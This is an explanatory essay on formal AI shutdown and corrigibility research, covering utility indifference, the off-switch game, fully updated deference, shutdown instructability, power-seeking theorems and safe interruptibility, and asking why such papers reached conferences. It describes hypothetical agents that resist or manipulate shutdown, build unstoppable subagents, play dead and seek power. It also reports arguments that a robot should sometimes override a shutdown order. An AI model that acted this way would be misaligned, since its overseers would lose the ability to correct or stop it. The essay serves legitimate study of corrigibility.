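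Armstrong's method, called utility indifference, recalculates the match for every first action. If nobody presses the button, U = U_N. If somebody does, U = U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The first term gives the agent the payoff it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the payoff it expects from shutting down. In the example with a shutdown payoff of 0, f is 10. The agent now expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so disabling it would only lower the agent's payoff by 1. The agent still shuts down after a press, because f depends only on a₁ and cannot affect the choice of a₂.

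Soares and colleagues proved that this agent chooses its first action exactly as if it maximized U_N and were certain that nobody would press the button. They found two ways this goes wrong.

An agent that is certain it will be fully compensated for a press has no reason to prepare for one. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Software that halts the machines after a press is worth 10 to the agent in normal operation and 0 after a press. Software that ignores the button is slightly quicker to write, so it is worth 10.01 in normal operation, but −1,000 after a press because the machines keep running. The compensation for a press is 10 with the safe software and 1,010.01 with the unsafe software. The safe software is therefore worth 10 and the unsafe software 10.01 whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent writes the unsafe software. Soares and colleagues showed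 that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the gain or how large the damage.

The agent also has a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent does nothing, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10, and the compensation after tails is also 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it then gets 10 either way. In a richer setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment so that the programmers would press it.

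Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the tendency to press the button after bad news. The failure with the machinery seemed harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it. They also could not say how much effort an agent should put into staying easy to shut down. An agent that put this above everything else might keep checking its button forever. Shutting down was also hard to define, since an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping at once. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open". MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced that the AI and Ethics workshop at AAAI 2015 had accepted their paper.

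### Berkeley's off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled *The Off-Switch Game* on the 2015 shutdown problem. They read MIRI's result as offering, at best, a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. They wanted a robot with a reason to leave the switch alone, so they set up the problem as an assistance game. A press of the switch then gives the robot information about what the human wants, unlike a power cut from a lightning strike.

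The robot has one action in mind, worth U_a to the human, and three possible moves. It can do the action without asking (a), which includes disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait (w(a)), in which case the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off (s). Being off is worth 0. The human knows U_a, and the robot has only a belief about it. If π(U_a) is the probability that the human allows the action, the robot's incentive to wait is

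Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who allows the action exactly when it is worth at least 0. For such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly yields 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, or 6 on average, so Δ is 4. The robot gains by waiting because the human vetoes the action in the bad case.

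If the human judges correctly only with probability q, deferring yields

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

which beats acting only when q is above 0.6. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only to a human who is right more often than the robot's own best guess.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this calculation. The robot can have any belief about U_a, and the human can be more reliable about good actions than about bad ones. The paper treats the game as non-cooperative because a robot and a human can disagree about what is good for the human.

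Corollary 1 shows that if the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. For example, if the robot knows that the action is worth 10 and the human wrongly presses the switch one time in a hundred, waiting yields 9.9 on average, so acting is better.

The Berkeley researchers also analysed a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

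Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random. The robot therefore waits when it is unsure and the human's decisions depend strongly on the action's value.

In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A robot with no idea what the human wants cannot choose a sensible action to propose.

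### A robot that has learned enough

In the example, the robot defers because it is unsure, and its uncertainty can shrink.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting yields | Deferring to a perfect human yields | Human must be right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 99% |

Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, is that a capable AI has better ways to learn what people want, such as observing them, than waiting for them to use the switch. Suppose the human is right 80% of the time. At a confidence of 0.6, deferring yields 4 and acting yields 2, so the robot defers. If it studies people until its confidence reaches 0.9, deferring yields 7 and acting yields 8, so it stops deferring. Once it has learned all it can, it has nothing more to learn from the human and is at best indifferent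 to the switch. The Berkeley researchers conceded part of this in their conclusion. In their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

A robot that has stopped deferring is dangerous only if it has become confident of something false. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a summary of the dispute for general readers, describes a hypothetical AI programmed to pursue human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. People could teach this AI a lot about colours without persuading it to stop making paperclips. If its prior gives zero probability to paperclips being bad, Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability, and the AI has to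 treat every attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey's 2018 paper for the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, shows that an assistance-game agent with an inaccurate prior may ignore instructions, including those meant to correct its most important errors. Carey and Everitt give a later example in *Human Control* (2023). An operator prefers one of three options, and the AI can manipulate the operator before asking which. The AI believes that manipulation shifts the answer by one place, so it manipulates the operator and corrects for the shift when it interprets the answer. An honest AI, which asks and obeys, gets 2/3 whether or not this belief is true. The manipulative AI gets slightly more than that if the belief is true, but −2/3 if manipulation doesn't affect the operator's answers, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting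 down.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (IJCAI 2017), Milli and colleagues found that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows their orders literally, so there is a trade-off between obedience and usefulness. Russell, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan were co-authors, so the Berkeley group published this limit of its own approach in the same year as the off-switch game.

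Russell's reply, as far as the off-switch paper contains one, is that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. He and his co-authors say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. They expect designers to prevent false confidence by representing the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They add in a footnote that the switch can still be useful when a robot knows the human's preferences exactly, because the human may know some fact that the robot doesn't. Other defenders of assistance games say that an AI that rejects a mistaken shutdown order is behaving as people should want, much as good parents ignore a furious toddler who wishes they were dead.

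These replies work when the robot does know better. MIRI wanted an off switch for the case where the programmers have made a mistake in the procedure by which the AI learns what people want, and in that case the AI's confidence is no evidence that it is right. The disagreement is partly about whether designers can get that procedure right, since corrigibility is less necessary if they can. Researchers who doubt it want corrigibility as a safeguard, but fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about human preferences cannot provide that safeguard by itself.

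### Obedience, vigilance and caution

By 2023 researchers had proposed several methods for making an AI accept shutdown but had no agreed definition of success. Carey and Everitt proposed a definition using structural causal influence models. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that the person never asks to stop, or open a new chat window after they do.

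A shutdown problem, in their definition, contains the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The AI makes a decision D₁, the human either requests shutdown (H = 0) or does not, and the AI then makes a second decision D₂. S is 0 if the AI and every subagent it has created have shut down, and U is the human's utility. Because D₂ and S are separate variables, the model can represent an agent that tries to obey but has already built something it cannot stop. The human can behave in any way, whereas the off-switch game allows only rational and noisily rational humans.

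An agent is shutdown instructable if it has three properties.

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever someone sets the request to "shut down", written P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. This covers requests that would never occur in practice.
- **Vigilance:** the agent makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human can see, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping. The human may also request it more often than necessary.
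- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral level of 0, or E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where U_{S=0} is the utility if the system shuts down. Otherwise an agent could stay on by making itself indispensable.

Together these guarantee that the agent's expected utility to the human is at least 0. The proof divides what the human might observe into two cases. When stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does, so the human gets exactly the utility of shutdown. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over both cases gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and by caution E[U_{S=0}] is at least 0.

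Carey and Everitt compared this with MIRI's informal definition point by point. Obedience covers assisting with shutdown and keeping the shutdown mechanism working. It also covers agents that the AI builds, because S includes subagents. Manipulation is only partly covered. The agent cannot use threats or deception to avoid a justified shutdown, but it could manipulate the human into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, since a vigilant human would still want it to continue. The new definition refers only to what the agent does, whereas MIRI's also refers to what it attempts, so testers can check the new one without looking inside the agent. However, they have to check it for a particular human, because the same agent may be safe with an attentive user and unsafe with a careless one.

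The formal definition also settled a discussion on the Alignment Forum. Alexander Turner had suggested that people want corrigible AI because it would not obstruct them if they changed their minds, and Michael Dennis had replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to not obstructing the human, as long as the change of mind does not make the human less vigilant. An agent that works out for itself when to shut down lacks this guarantee. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user, infers what the user really wants and then does the opposite of what the user says. If the user came to want only to be obeyed, the chatbot would score −1, which is worse than shutting down.

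Carey and Everitt then tested earlier methods against the definition. Under strong assumptions, utility indifference produces an agent that obeys every request it receives. Causal indifference, which MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed on the forum in 2016, does better. The agent optimizes for two worlds, one where someone from outside has set the button to "pressed" and one where they have set it to "not pressed", and ignores its own influence on which one occurs. It therefore prepares for shutdown and does not build machines that ignore the button. But it has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, and Carey and Everitt built an example in which agents using either method manipulate the human. They concluded that no existing method worked in every plausible toy example.

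Their own algorithm maximizes any chosen reward subject to the three properties as constraints. It is correct by definition, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. As they admit, designers who had that function could build an agent to maximize it, and a corrigible system was supposed to be safe even when its utility function was wrong. They suggest approximations, such as penalizing irreversible effects and having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, but the proof requires vigilance to hold with probability one.

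### When the AI knows more than the human

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell again co-authored, drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI has code that would delete some files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

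| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person is perfectly rational and the AI has the same payoffs as the person, yet in the best joint policy the AI sometimes bypasses the switch.

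Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer if it knows nothing that the human doesn't, and need never defer if the human knows nothing that it doesn't. Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the average payoff is 1 and the AI always asks. When the human can see the full number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but to reach it the AI has to run one kind of code without asking.

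Letting the AI send messages can also make it defer less. If it can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer, but in some games one extra message can turn an AI that always defers into one that almost never does. A person who ignores what the AI's silence or questions reveal can even be worse off with more information, which could give the AI an incentive to keep that person less informed. In all these cases except the last, the additional information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff. The results therefore show that an AI that helps people as much as possible may not always leave the switch to them, even if its goals are perfect.

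Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, asked where the robot's uncertainty comes from. In their game, the human first sends the robot a set of preferences, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses them to learn a utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. They proved again that a robot never disables the switch if the human is rational, and that if the human makes mistakes, the robot must be uncertain to defer. If communication has a cost, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

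They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. The theorem already implies this, so the simulations illustrate the result more than they test it. Benavoli and colleagues also count every decision not to defer as disabling the switch, which doesn't distinguish a robot that acts on its own judgement from one that sabotages its controls.

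Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) left uncertainty aside in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* and studied whether an agent known to shut down in one environment still does so in a slightly different one. They proved that, for near-optimal agents that do not "play dead", a small enough change to the environment adds less than one step to the bound on the average time before shutdown. An agent plays dead if it enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but from which it can escape. If agents can play dead, an arbitrarily small change can produce one that never shuts down. Their definition is weaker than shutdown instructability, since an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still meet it. They noted that corrigibility remained an open problem, nine years after MIRI had called it one.

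Philosophers have also worked on the problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would turn itself off before it harmed anyone, and its shutdown would warn people that it had acquired a dangerous ability. Such an AI might manipulate people into pressing the button, a risk described by MIRI's 2015 theorem about shutdown payoffs that are too high, but Goldstein argues that this risk is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought. In decision theory, a few simple conditions on an agent's preferences can have surprising consequences. Thornley (2025) uses this approach to look for conditions that would make an agent easy to shut down and that developers could train it to satisfy.

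### What each version gave up

| Version | Venue | What it gained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | AAAI workshop, 2015 | A definition that covers errors in the programmers' own specification | A solution |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | AAAI workshop, then IJCAI, 2017 | A robot with a positive reason to keep its switch | Safety when the robot's prior is wrong or it can learn in other ways |
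| *Human Control* | UAI, 2023 | A testable definition and a guarantee of benefit | A way to apply the definition without knowing the human's utility function |

MIRI's *Corrigibility* uses expected utility, a finite set of actions and proofs of a few lines. Any reviewer at AAAI could have followed it, so its mathematics does not explain why it stayed at a workshop. Unlike the other two papers, it has a negative result. The Berkeley researchers got a positive one by assuming that the AI's uncertainty covers whatever its designers got wrong, an assumption MIRI had already considered and rejected. Both later papers cite *Corrigibility* as the source of the problem, and Carey and Everitt thank Soares for comments on their draft.

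## Whether formalisms, algorithms or closeness to machine learning explain acceptance

MIRI's shutdown paper used only textbook decision theory but was published only at a workshop, so easy mathematics was not enough to get safety theory into a main conference. Other papers may have benefited from a model that reviewers knew, an algorithm or experiment, or a subject close to machine learning. Theory about an agent that no computer could run provides some of the best tests of these explanations.

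### AIXI and the reviewers

Reviewers may plausibly favor papers whose formalisms they know, but this would explain the difference only if MIRI's tools were unfamiliar, and many were not. Reviewers have several papers to read in a few weeks. Someone who knows POMDPs can see what the assistance game adds to them and can follow the reduction from two players to one. A new mathematical object takes longer to check, and a reviewer may not know whether anyone has invented it before. But the MIRI theorem-proving paper that impressed one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers used a standard system of logic for computer-checked proofs, and appeared at the Interactive Theorem Proving conference in 2015. MIRI's researchers also worked with game theory and with Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s.

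A Solomonoff predictor considers every program that might be producing its data, and a program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. Suppose one program treats the data as coin flips, and another, ten bits longer, predicts every bit correctly. The longer program starts with 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight, has equal weight after ten bits of data, and has 1,024 times the weight after twenty.

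The computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into a decision-maker called AIXI, the subject of his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. After a history h, AIXI predicts the result of an action a by averaging over every computable environment ν:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Here e is the next observation and reward. The weight w(ν | h) starts at 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and is then updated by Bayes' rule. AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward under ξ. It does not need the Markov assumption or access to the full state. No program can compute AIXI, partly because no program can find K(ν) for every environment.

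Mainstream conferences still published theory about AIXI. In 2015 Jan Leike, a doctoral student at the Australian National University, and Hutter published papers on it at UAI and at COLT, a leading conference on the theory of machine learning. The COLT paper showed how much AIXI depends on its prior. With a "dogmatic" prior, AIXI is almost sure that abandoning some fixed habit will bring zero reward forever, so it keeps the habit unless it expects next to nothing from it. AAAI accepted *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* in 2024, according to ML Anthology.

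So reviewers did not reject papers just because nobody could build the agents they described. Computability also does not explain why the full paper on logical induction remained a preprint. Its algorithm is computable, though far too slow to be practical, while papers about the uncomputable AIXI appeared in proceedings.

### An old question and a new oracle

AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Game theorists had met a similar difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each responds optimally to its beliefs and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to what the others will actually do. But a player's best response may be a strategy to which the others' beliefs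 give no probability.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how easily this happens. If each player considers every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", including the one where t is never, the best response to any beliefs over this set is also in the set. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response can fall outside the set. Game theorists had proved several impossibility results about larger sets, and Hutter listed the problem as open in 2009.

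Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, solved it with MIRI's reflective oracles. They considered all programs that can consult one such oracle. A weighted average of these programs is itself a program of the same kind, and so is the best response to it. To choose between actions α and β, an agent asks the oracle whether a certain program returns 1 with probability above one half. The program returns 1 with probability

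(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

where V, between 0 and 1, is the best expected reward after each action. The answer is yes if α is better and no if β is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. Each agent's hypotheses therefore include the other agents, even when all of them reason this way.

A grain of truth does not guarantee that agents reach an equilibrium if they don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues described two players of matching pennies with dogmatic priors. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the time. The other always plays heads and wins one third, although it could win every round by responding to the pattern. Both keep their strategies because their priors make changing seem too risky. Agents that use Thompson sampling pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act on it for a while.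 They explore enough to avoid this problem and converge to an approximate equilibrium.

UAI accepted the paper in 2016, although it describes its solution as "purely theoretical". It does include a proof that a program can approximate one of the oracles by searching through partial lists of answers and backtracking whenever a list cannot be extended consistently. The proofs about several agents are in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

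Fallenstein and other MIRI researchers published two papers on reflective oracles in 2015, at smaller conferences on logic and on artificial general intelligence. The oracle was just as unfamiliar in 2016, but a paper that year used it to solve what MIRI announced as a "longstanding open problem in game theory". The paper also included a short dictionary translating reinforcement learning terms into game theory. MIRI staff described it as the only paper they had sent Open Philanthropy that they had optimized for publication. Addressing a known problem seems to have mattered more than using a known formalism. The causal researchers had a similar advantage with their result on value of information, which others had already tried to prove.

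The problem also arises in assistance games, where the human and the robot have to predict each other. The forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* argued that nobody could prove reasonable guarantees for such games under fairly realistic assumptions without solving it. The Berkeley researchers had avoided the problem by assuming that both players follow one plan, so a reviewer could accept their theorem without considering the problem MIRI was working on.

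### Power-seeking in two formalisms

A better test of whether familiar formalism explains acceptance would compare the same claim in two notations. Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents with almost any goal will want to survive and gain resources comes close to allowing this. MIRI's Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalized it in a 2016 AAAI workshop paper, assuming that the agent's utility depends on resources. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought this was a big assumption and asked what resources are and why an AI's utility function must depend on them.

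Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, needed only a finite Markov decision process. They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R is the highest total reward the agent can get under reward function R, and the formula averages over a distribution of reward functions. It leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot affect, and rescales the rest to an amount per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent cares mainly about the long run, POWER is 1/2 in a state with no choices, 2/3 in a state with a choice between two permanent outcomes, and 3/4 in a state with a choice among three.

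Turner's forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a small example. An agent can eat candy now, or it can wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Whatever it ends up with lasts forever. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Candy is best in two of the six possible orders, and waiting is optimal in the other four.

The theorems generalize this reasoning. For any reward function that favours the option with fewer outcomes, swapping the rewards of some states produces one that favours the option with more. So at least half of the versions of a reward function that such swaps can produce favour the option with more outcomes. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out. If a thousand other permanent outcomes are available only to an agent that stays on, shutdown is the best outcome for about one reward function in a thousand.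 In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

NeurIPS accepted the paper for 2021 and filed it under theory and reinforcement learning. Turner had explained an earlier version in a 2019 series on the forum. Before the conference, Turner and colleagues removed the assumption that each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. This history fits the explanation that a familiar formalism helps a paper get accepted, because the MDP is the standard model in reinforcement learning and the MIRI version had stayed at a workshop. But Turner and colleagues also proved more than the MIRI version did, from weaker assumptions, so a reviewer could have preferred their paper regardless of the formalism.

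Turner and colleagues were careful to say that their theorems cover optimal policies in fully observable environments and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems are about how many reward functions make seeking power optimal, but designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues also found an environment in which the move with more POWER is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. At NeurIPS, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the analysis to decision-makers that are not optimal, including some that learn. The original paper had suited its reviewers very well, but in May 2023 Turner, its main author, added a note to the forum post calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Philosophers, including Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems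 do not show*, have continued to examine the theorems.

### Theorems without experiments

Turner and colleagues illustrated their theorems with small examples but trained no agents. *Agent Incentives*, which AAAI accepted, has only definitions, proofs and invented examples. The 2016 assistance game paper does have an algorithm and a simulated experiment, but the other two papers show that safety theory could get into a main conference without either.

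Another example is *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 UAI paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong, who was affiliated with both the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. It describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The outdoor job therefore brings 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. The person only wanted to protect the robot from the rain, but has taught it to avoid the more important job.

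Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT the one it follows during an interruption, the probability of action a after history h is

θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

I(h) shows whether the person wants to interrupt, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys. An agent is safely interruptible if, as θ rises towards 1, its own policy still becomes as good as that of an agent nobody would ever interrupt. θ has to rise gradually because an agent that people always stop in the same place never learns what lies beyond it.

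Whether a learning algorithm meets this definition depends on how it values the next step. After an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, two standard algorithms move their estimate of the action's value towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and an agent can either stay in one room for a reward of 0.9 per step or move back and forth between two rooms for a reward of 1 per step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving is worth 2. If a person interrupts the agent in the second room at least half the time and forces an action that earns no reward, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa's estimates include the forced actions, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts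 it. Q-learning always uses the best available next action, so its estimates still favour moving. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in any finite environment where the agent can get from every state to every other, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safe if it computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The same paper also covers an uncomputable agent defined by Hutter and Tor Lattimore. This agent lists all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and sometimes explores at random. With small changes it too is safely interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. But they assumed that the operator has already given the agent the correct reward function, so they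 did not address the mistaken specifications that *Corrigibility* was about.

Reviewers did judge experiments when a paper had them. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), another safety paper, some reviewers worried about its tests in small grid worlds with simple rewards, but they agreed to accept it after the reply satisfied them. A paper that offers only theorems doesn't invite this kind of objection, because it doesn't promise a practical method. Logical induction came with an algorithm, so the lack of one can't explain why the full paper did not appear in proceedings.

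### Which mainstream conference

Closeness to machine learning explains acceptance better when the conferences are considered separately. UAI and AAAI have long published work on logic, probability and causality, so a paper about influence diagrams or an ideal Bayesian reasoner was not unusual there. The theory in this comparison that reached NeurIPS and ICML was mostly about Markov decision processes or what a trained policy would do. Assistance games, the faster algorithm for solving them, the power-seeking theorems and the proof that general agents contain world models are all examples. *Agent Incentives*, whose criteria do not involve training, appeared in AAAI's track on philosophy and ethics.

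Two researchers, Leike and Tom Everitt, worked on both sides of this line. Both studied idealized agents with Hutter in Australia before joining DeepMind. The table lists some of their papers by subject. The venues come from the computer science bibliography dblp, ML Anthology and the papers' own references.

| Researcher | Subject | Model of the agent | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | AIXI's dependence on its prior | Idealized | COLT 2015 |
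| Leike | Computability of AIXI | Idealized | UAI 2015 |
| Leike and Everitt | Decision theory over many steps | Idealized | Algorithmic Decision Theory 2015 |
| Leike | Thompson sampling | Idealized | UAI 2016 |
| Leike | Grain of truth | Idealized, with an oracle | UAI 2016 |
| Everitt | Agents that seize their own reward signal | Idealized | Artificial General Intelligence 2016 |
| Everitt | Death and suicide in universal AI | Idealized | Artificial General Intelligence 2016 |
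| Leike | Learning from human preferences | Trained neural network | NeurIPS 2017 |
| Everitt | Incentives | Causal diagram | AAAI 2021 |
| Everitt | Reward tampering | Causal diagram | *Synthese* 2021 |
| Everitt | Shutdown | Causal diagram | UAI 2023 |
| Everitt | World models in robust agents | Causal model | ICLR 2024 |
| Everitt | World models in general agents | Markov decision process | ICML 2025 |

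Apart from a joint paper on decision theory, Leike's and Everitt's papers on idealized agents in the table appeared at different conferences. Leike asked whether an ideal agent learns to act optimally and how uncomputable it is. Learning theorists already asked these questions about other agents, and UAI and COLT accepted the papers. Everitt asked whether such an agent would seize control of its reward signal or want to die, and those papers appeared at the small conference on artificial general intelligence, where MIRI had also published on reflective oracles.

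Everitt later returned to the reward-signal problem using the new notation of causal diagrams, but that paper appeared in a philosophy journal rather than at a machine learning conference. Everitt's papers reached ICLR and ICML when they proved what capable agents must have learned, which is a question about trained systems. Between the two periods, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed the whole subject for IJCAI, which has a separate track for surveys.

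Leike moved further towards experiments. The 2017 NeurIPS paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained neural networks on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In the same year, Leike, Everitt, Orseau and others at DeepMind turned safe interruptibility into a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an agent has to cross a tile on which it has a 50% chance of being stopped, and can step on a button that disables the interruption. Anyone could run the code, and the paper came out as a preprint. Leike did not give up the older subject, and co-wrote *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* with Hutter and Taylor in 2025.

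Mainstream conferences had already accepted Leike's work on uncomputable agents, so these careers don't show that computable models explain acceptance. Both researchers also joined DeepMind at about the time they changed style, so the table can't separate the effect of their new subjects from that of their new employer.

Familiarity and closeness to machine learning predict the same result for assistance games, so that case can't show which one explains acceptance. Causal incentive analysis was accepted at AAAI and UAI because it answered questions that causal inference researchers were already asking, and at ICLR and ICML when it turned to trained agents. MIRI's papers fit the same pattern. The grain of truth paper answered a question from game theory, and the theorem-proving paper was aimed at people who build proof systems. Even logical induction was published, in a short version, in the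 proceedings of a conference where logicians and philosophers already discussed how to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

Almost all the evidence for this pattern comes from accepted papers, because conferences rarely publish their rejections. The only known negative reviews are of *Inductive Coherence*. According to Soares, IJCAI's reviewers thought it was well written and apparently correct but did not quite understand what problem it was solving.

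## Whether framing explains acceptance

The IJCAI reviewers' trouble with *Inductive Coherence* may have come from how MIRI presented it. The Berkeley and DeepMind researchers may have done better because they described their work as useful for self-driving cars and recommender systems, while MIRI described its own as preparation for superintelligence.

### How the papers open

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their 2016 paper on assistance games with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they want. They then discuss King Midas and the textbook vacuum robot. Only one sentence of the introduction deals with superintelligence. In it, they cite Bostrom for the long-term importance of the problem and promise "short-term utility for the design of usable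 AI systems". A reviewer who had never worried about superintelligence could take the paper as a study of how robots should learn from people.

*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four researchers, discusses advanced AI much more openly. It quotes Turing's remark that if machines came to think better than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if people could still cut the power. It suggests that switching off an advanced AI system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go, and that its two players could "at the most extreme" stand for the human race and the sum of all AI systems. The toddler in the driverless car appears only later, to illustrate a human whose decisions a robot should not trust. IJCAI accepted the paper for its main track, so this openness evidently didn't keep it out. Reviewers could also judge the paper on its technical contribution. It presents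 the robot's uncertainty about its objective as a generalization of AI's standard model of a rational agent, and compares its main theorem to the familiar result that information never has a negative expected value.

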